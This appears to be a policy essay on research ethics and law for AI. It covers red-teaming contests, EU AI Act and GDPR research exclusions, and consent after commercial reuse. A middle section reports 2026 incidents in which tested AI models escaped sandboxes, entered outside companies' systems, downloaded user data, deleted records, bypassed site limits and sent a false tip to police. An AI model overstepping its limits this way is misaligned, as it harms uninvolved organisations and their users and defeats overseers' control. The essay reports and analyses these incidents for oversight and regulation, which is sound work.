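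The prize pool was $40,000, or about $86 per participant. The average participant made 585 attempts. If each attempt took only a minute, that is nearly ten hours of work at less than $9 an hour, well below what Anthropic had paid its crowdworkers a few years earlier. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so many others may have won very little.

Many contestants don't compete mainly for the money. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer who started because it was fun to see the models fail. In almost a year, he entered more than 1,000 challenges on the startup's site and made $10,000.

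In June 2025, Gray Swan's entry terms required contestants to be adults and to agree that the company would not be liable for any damages. Contestants also gave the company and its partners an irrevocable worldwide licence to use and share their entries "for any purpose". This licence is broader than Gray Swan's general *Terms of Service* (2024), under which users own what they type and the company may use it for purposes that include improving its services.

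The entry terms don't mention disturbing material. The risk of encountering it was probably low in this contest, which mostly simulated office work and shopping. Other contests on the site have involved violent or unlawful content, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier contest with almost 2,000 participants and $171,800 in prizes.

The contestants' work went mainly to the organisers and their partners. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. The British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were to receive everything. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data, including participants' strategies, to improve its own security tests. The public got the testing software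 and 95 attacks on one open model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Gray Swan had good reason to withhold the rest, since working attacks could help criminals.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from 19 contests to test new AI models, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company relaunched the contest site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). It also announces in *Latest News* that investors have put $40 million into the company.

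Gray Swan describes its contests differently to different customers. *Test Safety at Scale*, for AI developers, calls the contest site the "world's largest adversarial AI research environment", with more than 23,000 people. *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, for businesses that want protection, says the site "isn't a research lab publishing papers" and that every new technique feeds into customers' defences. Both descriptions are partly true, since the contests contribute to both papers and products. But a contestant who saw only the first would think she was volunteering for a research project.

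### Workers or research subjects

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that labour and workplace safety rules should protect crowdworkers who help carry out research, and that research rules should apply when someone studies the workers themselves. The first description fits red-teamers fairly well, because a successful attack mostly provides information about the model. Labour law also deals with low pay and injury at work, which a consent form doesn't prevent.

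Labour law protects few of these people in practice. The US minimum wage applies to employees, and online platforms generally treat crowdworkers as independent contractors, so Anthropic seems to have met the minimum by choice. Contestants have even less protection, because nobody employs them and they have agreed not to hold Gray Swan liable. Under the symmetry argument, a crowdworker has the same status as a researcher who does the same task, but she still lacks the researcher's salary and an employer with duties towards her.

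Other scholars, including Boaz Shmueli and colleagues in 2021, suggest treating all crowdworkers as human subjects. An independent board could then check that workers would be warned and free to stop before any of them saw disturbing material. However, companies that fund their own red-teaming would usually remain outside the Common Rule. Classifying the work as research would also not settle whether it can be reused commercially, because the rule requires a statement about commercial profit for biological samples but not for text.

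That leaves the contract as the main protection against unwanted reuse. Gray Swan's terms are clearer about reuse than Anthropic's notice, because a contestant who reads them knows that she is permitting every use. But she can't learn from them which uses to expect, and she can't negotiate. In June 2025 the entry page mentioned neither Shade nor Cygnal, although Gray Swan could easily have added the sentence it uses to advertise them.

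## AI capability tests that reached outside systems

Gray Swan's contestants accept very broad terms, but they can read them before they attack a model. In 2026, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing got into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. Most of these tests were hacking exercises, which developers give a model, often with its usual safeguards off, to learn how dangerous it could be. The exercise should stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world.

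### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for helping to investigate and repair the damage, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

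By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that its models had affected more outside organisations than it first said. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, mentions customers' systems at other AI infrastructure services. One of the models involved was experimental and unreleased.

Earlier that year, in May, OpenAI's models had left another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public site for sharing software, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI has since disclosed more about how its models misbehave, including six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

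### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and, on July 24, identified three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The company notified the organisations on July 27, but at first could reach only two. Neither had noticed anything, so they might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

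In the most serious of the three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic said in July that the model had reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems. One was at a security company, and the model went on to access more of that company's infrastructure. An internal research model got into a third company's application but stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

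Anthropic had told all the models that they had no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. When its researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

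The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August, so the people affected did not hear about it for at least six months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23 and restarted them with new controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that monitors each test, blocks attempts to leave the sandbox and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what is off limits and to monitor it continuously. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate for at least eight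 weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

These precautions are sensible, and none required a scientific advance. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had checked some risky evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Google and the UK AI Security Institute

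Google made a similar disclosure on September 18. Soares reports that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test after treating them as part of the exercise.

On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic thought its own tests were sealed, and that difference may matter legally.

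### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Claude also acted on live websites during tests and internal work unrelated to hacking. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

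Anthropic told the police on October 7, almost twelve weeks later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The tip therefore did little practical harm, but the police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

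Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also run commands on a server, submitted another sensitive form and accessed data that the owners had restricted or charged for. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

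Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. It said it was changing Claude's training because, in most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

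### What the AI Act excludes

The EU's AI Act works largely like a product safety law. It applies when a company places an AI system or model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. Two provisions exclude research from its scope, so the Act does not apply to that work at all, though journalists usually call these exclusions a research exemption.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The exclusion has no time limit, so a university that builds a model only to study how flies walk could use it for years without coming under the Act.

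Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion can therefore cover a company preparing a product, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Recital 25 is part of the Act's preamble, which judges can use to interpret the articles but not to override them. According to the recital, the Act does not cover product-oriented research until the product goes on the market or into service, when the company must comply. Any system that was not built solely for science remains subject to the Act, even if someone uses it for research.

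Article 2(6) would probably not have helped the companies in most of these incidents, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were commercial models and Anthropic calls hacking evaluations a critical step in developing and releasing its models. The companies have a much better argument under Article 2(8).

But the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, applies this duty to the whole life of a model, including development before release. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, told Soares that the duty begins with a model's "large pre-training run" and lasts until its retirement. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's article excluding development before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose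 model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

One way to reconcile the two is to treat the duty as a condition of selling the model. A company could develop a model without being subject to the Act, but if it then sold the model in the EU, it would have to show that it had managed the risks during development.

### An unreleased model tested in isolation

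Suppose a company is finishing a powerful model that it plans to sell in Europe. It runs hacking tests in a sealed environment, and nothing gets out. Article 2(8) excludes the tests themselves, because they happen before release and not in real-world conditions.

The Commission holds that the company must still consider whether the test environment's seal could fail. That seems reasonable for a model that goes on sale, because the duty would otherwise not cover the period when developers know least about what their model can do.

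If the company abandons the model, however, there is no sale to trigger the duty. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was a prototype that the company did not plan to release. On this reading, the prototype's tests might fall outside the Act altogether, even though it got into a real company's application.

### The same model reaching an outside server

Testing in real-world conditions would end the exclusion. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. If the seal fails and the model gets into a hospital supplier's server, the accident does not fit that definition well, because the company never meant to test anything there. The UK institute's test on the live internet comes closer, though trying to hack things is not obviously the "intended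 purpose" of a general-purpose model.

Several lawyers therefore think Article 2(8) puts these incidents outside the Commission's authority, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who is more cautious, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market.

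The lawyers' reading follows the text closely, but it has the odd result that a company loses the exclusion if it carefully plans a real-world test and keeps the exclusion if it leaves an internet connection open by mistake. Poor precautions make it easier for a developer to say that the test was only meant to happen in a laboratory.

The Commission may not have to argue about whether an accident is a real-world test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the poor preparation that let the model out. This is the Commission's best argument, at least for a model that the company later sells, but it relies on the disputed view that the duty applies before release.

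The Commission has taken a similar view of the RubyGems incident. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required, so it seems to regard at least some escapes from testing as reportable. No court has yet decided whether that view is right.

Article 2(8) does not protect a company that retests a model already on sale. Developers often retest models this way, for example when a new hacking benchmark comes out, so each model's release date could matter a great deal in any case the Commission brings.

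### A model used to build its successor

In the last example, the company keeps the model in-house, and its engineers use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. AI developers call this internal deployment. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Writing before the 2026 incidents, he argues that the Act covers most internal deployment.

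His argument starts with the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". Giving an AI system to engineers in a company's Paris office would therefore count, even if no customer ever saw it. Article 2(8) would then no longer apply, because it covers only what happens before a system is put into service.

A company could reply that this definition concerns AI systems, not general-purpose models, which come under the Act only when someone places them on the market. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software and tools that let people use it. Pistillo responds that under Recital 97, a model also counts as being on the market when the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers can do little with a bare model, so they nearly always use a system.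 He adds that the opposite reading would cover a company's weaker internal tools while leaving out its most powerful models.

The company might then cite Article 2(6) and call the work scientific research. The Act does not define this term, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from product development. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, while finding a cheaper way to train the next commercial model would be product development, and the Act would apply to it.

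He admits that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, while a general discovery about how models learn could easily end up in a product. The word "sole" supports his argument more than the chemicals law does. A company that uses one model both to study deception and to speed up its next release can hardly claim that science is the only purpose.

Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes from these duties, provided the processes are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption, which helps developers, only in a footnote. It could cover a tool for booking meeting rooms, but it is much harder to apply to a model used to build the next model, because the next model is the developer's product.

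Location may be a stronger defence. If all the engineers work in California, the company can say that it has put nothing into service in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so Pistillo thinks that sending a system's research results to European staff might bring the system under the Act. But a company could avoid this fairly easily by keeping the project and its output in the US.

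### Whether the Act covers ordinary academic research

Wernick and Meding worry instead that the Act covers ordinary academic research. The wording gives them some grounds for concern, because many university teams now adapt commercial models, which were not developed solely for science, rather than building their own. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so a system built only for research might qualify for the research exemption even if the model inside it does not, but the Act leaves this unclear.

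Publishing results can also cause problems, because academics usually want to release their software so that others can check their work. Pistillo cites an argument by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that once a system is public, research is arguably no longer its only purpose. A team that wants to try a tutoring system in a real school also has to consider whether this counts as testing in real-world conditions.

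The Act does not necessarily impose heavy duties on those it covers, since the duties depend on what a system does and how powerful it is. Recital 109 also exempts people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research, though Pistillo doubts that a recital can go further than the article it explains. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have many lawyers, a small university team may still need to find one to learn what the Act requires of it.

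The two worries are compatible because both exclusions favour work that stays inside an organisation, and companies can keep their work private more easily than universities. A professor who posts a modest system online may come under the Act sooner than a company testing a far more powerful model in secret.

### The Commission's inquiries

By August 1, 2026, the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now demand information and access to a model, fine a developer, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is a small team for examining the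 world's most advanced models.

By September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacked organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that day that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

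On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, officials had asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether any victims were in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

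Members of the European Parliament and outside experts disagree about what the Commission can achieve with these powers. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office needs more staff, expertise and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks removing a model from the market is a powerful penalty but doubts it would prevent the next accident, because a company could say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes its safety problems. That would address this kind of incident more directly, but the Commission would first have to establish that it can regulate testing.

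### Outsiders as research subjects who were never asked

The people affected by these tests are much like research subjects. They bore a risk so that others could learn something, which is the Belmont Report's main reason for protecting volunteers. But nobody asked for their consent, and no independent committee had to weigh the danger to them first. Many also depended on the researchers to tell them what had happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

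European lawmakers recognised the similarity for planned tests. Separate provisions on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, generally require companies to get informed consent from people who take part in real-world testing. No comparable step exists for people whose records a model reaches by accident.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic was not studying the companies that Claude entered. By the test that Kaushik and colleagues apply to crowdworkers, the experiment produced information about the model, not about the people whose data the model reached. In Facebook's emotional contagion study, by contrast, the researchers wanted to know how users would react. Even if the Common Rule applied to a private company's tests, most outsiders would probably not count as human subjects, so a review board judging risks to subjects might not consider the risks to them.

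Consent is also the wrong remedy for an accident. Anthropic could not have asked permission from companies it never intended to involve, and nobody would sensibly agree in advance to an attack from a stranger's experiment. Those companies are more like people who live near a chemical plant, who rely on the plant to contain its chemicals, warn them quickly of any leak and pay for the damage. However, liability law may not guarantee payment here. Gori notes that under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

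One protection from medical research does carry over. An ethics board that lets researchers study people without their consent can require the researchers to explain the study to them afterwards, and a company can likewise explain an accident to the people it affected. Anthropic notified the organisations quickly, within three days of identifying the July incidents. But Opus 4.7 had entered a company's database that held data about the company's users, and Anthropic's July account describes contacting organisations without mentioning the people whose data they held.

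The Philadelphia tip is much closer to research without consent, because contact with real websites was part of the task. Anthropic selected pages at random and had Claude carry out tasks on them, and the police did not know they were taking part. The company could have used copies of the pages. Copies would have been less realistic and taken more work, but submitting a form on one would not have sent anything to a murder inquiry.

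## Commercial research in data protection law

The AI Act excludes some research altogether, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies when researchers use personal data. It does relax several rules for scientific research, so a company whose work counts as scientific research may reuse data that it otherwise couldn't. The UK has recently written a definition of scientific research into law, and the EU is negotiating one.

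### Purpose limitation and the research allowances

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation considers how closely it relates to the original, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist.

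Every use, even a compatible one, needs a legal basis, such as a person's consent, a legally recognised task in the public interest, or the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless people's own interests outweigh them.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explains how research differs in a draft published for consultation, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The main allowances are:

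- **Reuse:** The law presumes that scientific research is compatible with whatever purpose the data were first collected for, so the organisation can skip the comparison.
- **Storage:** An organisation may keep data after the original purpose is finished if it will use them solely for research or a few similar purposes. It has to name at least an area of research.
- **Deletion and objection:** It can refuse to delete someone's data if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It can reject an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.
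- **Notice:** If it got the data from someone else, it need not inform each person individually where that would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.

In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if the study can be done with it, and otherwise should replace names with codes where possible. Depending on the risks, they may also need ethics review, a secure platform or a contract that forbids re-identification. The EDPB reads the allowances narrowly. For example, researchers studying many thousands of people can seldom refuse to delete one person's data, because the study can usually be done without it.

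### Which commercial research already qualified

Private money has never disqualified research under the GDPR. Recital 159, part of the law's preamble, calls for a broad reading that includes "privately funded research" and technological development. The EDPB accepts that researchers may also have a commercial aim, and suggests six signs that work is genuinely scientific:

- it follows a systematic method;
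- it meets the ethical standards of its field;
- others can verify the results, and the researchers share them now or will later;
- qualified researchers work independently and are free to publish;
- it aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- it could contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

An organisation that meets all six can presume its work qualifies. One that misses some has to justify the claim.

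In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up and a university study bias in generative models. An ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The project counts as scientific research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In another example, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases and share the findings with nobody, and this does not count as scientific research. Much commercial AI development falls between the two, since a developer may employ excellent scientists and invent new methods but publish little and have no outside reviewer.

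The presumption of compatibility lets an organisation reuse data for research without comparing the new purpose with the original one. But the EDPB says the organisation should make that comparison if it collected data for research and now wants to use them for something else.

### A voice study that becomes a product

Suppose a company records 5,000 volunteers to study how speech changes with age. It relies on their consent, a university ethics board reviews the plan, and the company publishes a peer-reviewed paper. Two years later, it wants to train a transcription service on the recordings and sell subscriptions.

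The study itself easily qualifies as research. If the company planned a second study on regional accents, its purpose would be presumed compatible with the original one, but the company would still need to check whether the volunteers' consent covered the new study.

If the product team decides what to build and publishes nothing, training the service looks much more like the retailer's analysis, so the company has to compare the new purpose with the original one. The volunteers agreed to have their voices used in a study, and that consent doesn't extend to a product, even though the two uses are related and a transcription service probably won't harm them. The company would normally have to ask them again or establish another legal basis, and tell them about the new purpose before training starts.

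The company would also lose the law's other allowances for research. If it kept the recordings because it would use them only for research, that justification would fail once it used them in a product. It also could not refuse a volunteer's request to delete their recordings on the ground that the service needs them.

However, the EDPB's approach leaves a gap, because its start-up may use the results of research commercially, and in AI the result is often a trained model. If the voice company trained a transcription model as part of the published study, it could later sell that model without using the recordings again, and argue that it was using a research finding and had no new purpose to justify. That argument is weaker if the model has memorised recordings and so still contains personal data. It also wouldn't cover retraining the model on the recordings for paying customers. But a company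 that plans ahead could do most of the valuable work before the research stage ends.

### The UK's definition

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and amended it with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, the amended law has defined scientific research as research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. Technological development can qualify if it fits the same description. Public health studies count only if they are also in the public interest.

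Much of this was already in Recital 159, but UEA Law School points out that the recital had no legal force. The definition does not mention publication, independence or outside review, so most of what the EDPB assesses using its six signs has to be assessed under the word "reasonably".

In January 2025 the House of Lords voted for a stricter version that required all such research to be in the public interest, after peers warned that AI companies could otherwise present product development as science. Ministers thought the condition would burden researchers, and the government removed it in the Commons. A company studying speech therefore does not have to show a public interest, although a university studying an outbreak does.

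The Act is stricter than the GDPR when an organisation collected data on the legal basis of consent, because the organisation cannot then use the research presumption to justify a new purpose. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) list the few other ways to justify one. For the voice company, the only realistic option is to ask the volunteers for consent again, even if training the product could reasonably be described as scientific.

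The Act allows broad consent when it is impossible to fully identify the research purposes in advance. The request must fit recognised ethical standards and, as far as the research allows, let people consent to only part of it.

The protection applies only when consent is the legal basis for using the data. Signing a form to join a study does not necessarily make it so, though few volunteers would notice the difference. UK Biobank, for instance, relies on legitimate and public interests to process its volunteers' data, even though they signed a consent form. If the voice company did the same, the restriction would not apply. It could describe its new speech model as technological development and, if that was reasonable, the law would treat the reuse as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The EDPB's approach is better: an organisation that offers consent as a safeguard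 must respect it whatever its legal basis.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own definition of scientific research on November 19, 2025, in a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the text reproduced by Compliance & Risks, the term covers research "which can also support innovation", including technological development. The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It may also "further a commercial interest".

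These conditions resemble three of the EDPB's six signs. The Commission left out the other three (systematic method, shared results and independent researchers), which an outsider could check most easily. The voice company could say that its service applies known techniques in a new way and helps people with hearing loss follow conversations. It would still have to show that this was research and not ordinary product work, but it would not have to publish anything. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the definition matters for AI development that "straddles research and production".

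In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They supported a common definition because it would make the law more certain and consistent, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement. They also recommended making the definition clearer, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. They objected much more strongly to a separate plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

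Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* describes 22 amendments on research that members of the European Parliament submitted. Four would delete the definition. The Socialists and Democrats want research kept "functionally separated" from commercial monetisation, tracking and profiling. Some liberals would expressly count AI development and training as research, while some conservatives would do so only before a system goes on the market. Members on the far left and far right tried to exclude AI altogether.

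A recital to the EU's Data Governance Act, which deals with data sharing, provides a precedent for a narrower definition. It leaves out research that a company carries out to develop, enhance or optimise products or services, so the voice company's product training would clearly not qualify. But the recital belongs to a different law, and the Commission did not copy it.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* still described the negotiations with Parliament as upcoming on November 27, so any change to the definition was still only a proposal in early December.

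Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects any agreed wording to influence other laws, including a possible copyright exception for research. EU governments also want to open personal data to AI training, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and this part of the package may matter more to AI companies. The campaign group noyb says it creates "massive loopholes for AI". If a company can openly train a product on personal data, it has less reason to call the work research.

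### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives companies fewer legal grounds for processing personal data than the GDPR does. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat consent and "legitimate uses" as the two grounds. The legitimate uses are a closed list that includes state benefits, court orders, medical emergencies and some employment purposes. The Act has no general ground like the GDPR's legitimate interests, so a company cannot decide for itself that its interest in training a model outweighs its customers' privacy.

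That leaves companies little room to repurpose customer data for AI. One listed use covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose without objecting. A customer who phones about a bill has not volunteered her voice to train a transcription service, so the company would need her consent.

The Act exempts processing that is necessary for research, provided nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets government standards. The voice study could therefore fall entirely outside the Act. Once the company used the recordings for its paid service, it would need consent for that purpose, unless it could argue that the training was also research. The Act doesn't define research, so Indian regulators could face the same argument as European ones. More would be at stake in India, because a company that won the argument would escape the Act's other duties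 as well as the purpose rule. The government published detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of the duties.

### Whether the funder should matter

The case for ignoring who funds research is strong. A drug company's clinical trial can teach doctors as much as a university's, and the EDPB's first example of scientific research is a drug company's trial. Universities also take industry money and license patents. A rule based on who pays would be easy to avoid, since a company could fund a nonprofit to do the research. MRS (2026), a trade body for market researchers, welcomes the EU proposal's recognition of commercial research. The group Privacy Next thinks lawmakers deliberately chose a broad concept of scientific research in Recital 159, and wants the EDPB to withdraw its guidelines until the Omnibus negotiations finish.

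EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, replies that the Commission's definition blurs the line between public-interest research and commercial data exploitation. It fears that companies will rely on the research allowances for large-scale AI development and optimisation. Each allowance takes away some of people's control over the data a company holds about them, such as the right to have a recording deleted. This loss is easier to justify when others can use the findings. If the voice company keeps its findings secret, the volunteers have given up some control mainly for the company's benefit, and outsiders cannot check whether the work was scientific.

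EDRi's objection can be met without a rule about funding. Science Europe, which represents research funders and institutions, wants the law to define research by its activity and methods, and by its openness and scientific independence. This definition would include a company's published trial but exclude a university's secret project for an advertiser. It seems the best answer to both sides, although any company will struggle to prove independence because its researchers usually need permission to publish results that embarrass their employer.

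Publication is easier to check, but the EDPB's draft makes the requirement too easy to meet. Researchers need only plan to share results "in the future", and they may withhold some material to protect trade secrets. The voice company could claim research treatment, promise a paper, and be selling its product before anyone noticed that the paper had not appeared. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking for a publication date when the company first claims research treatment.

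## Consent and oversight after the change to commercial use

Most proposals for protecting contributors after research becomes product work depend on identifying when the change happened. Two American systems for other technologies already define that moment by rule.

### When research status ends

Companies that make diagnostic tests may sell products the FDA has not cleared while those products are in the laboratory research phase, but must label them "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." In guidance from November 2013, the FDA explained that it considers everything the company does, not only the label. If a company's advertisements describe a clinical use, or its staff help a hospital set the product up to diagnose patients, the FDA can treat it as a diagnostic product and apply the full rules.

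This test leaves a gap in how customers use the products. In a 2011 draft, the FDA would have told companies to stop selling to laboratories they knew were using the products on patients, but it dropped that instruction after objections. A company that advertises carefully can probably keep selling to such laboratories under the research label.

California's rules for driverless cars depend on facts that are easier to observe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Deployment begins when members of the public who don't work for the manufacturer operate the car, or when the company sells it, leases it or charges for rides outside a testing programme. A company has to apply for each permit, so it can't move between stages just by describing its work differently.

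The testing permits also protect people who never agreed to take part. Before a company tests without a driver, it must notify the local authorities and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. The department can withdraw permission for one stage and leave another in place. In October 2023, after a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let the company keep testing with safety drivers.

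Under a rule like California's, ChatGPT would have counted as deployed on its first day, because anyone could use it. Under one like the FDA's, a regulator would have had to study how OpenAI promoted it, and the "research preview" might have lasted until subscriptions began. California's approach seems better for AI systems, though it needs an agency with the staff to judge applications. The approach works less well for data, because nothing was being offered to the public when Memorial Sloan Kettering licensed its slides to Paige. For data, the equivalent of deployment would be when a new organisation receives them, or when the existing holder starts building something to sell.

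### Asking contributors again

The most direct response to a change of use is to ask people again. The data holder describes the new use, names the company and explains what happens if people refuse. Dynamic consent makes this routine because participants already have an account where they can answer. UK Biobank could have asked its volunteers this way about insurers using their data, and OpenAI could have asked its first users whether it could keep training on their old conversations after it began selling subscriptions.

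Healthcare Law Insights, a law firm's blog, advises research institutions to check their old consent forms for wording on AI, combined datasets and commercial use, then decide whether seeking consent again is feasible or required. Its claim that old forms almost never cover such uses is too sweeping, since the University of Chicago's admission form mentioned commercial value in 2015, and US law often requires no consent for de-identified data. But the check takes little effort, and few of the organisations in the earlier cases seem to have done it before signing a contract.

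General-purpose models make a new consent request harder to write, because it could name the first company to use a model but not every later one. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers used to need labelled recordings of brain activity, so data on seizures mostly went into seizure detectors. This kept uses closer to what people had expected. A foundation model learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting missing stretches, and developers can later adapt it to tasks nobody had in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a surveillance firm downloads a model that academics trained on old research data and turns it into a tool for monitoring employees' stress.

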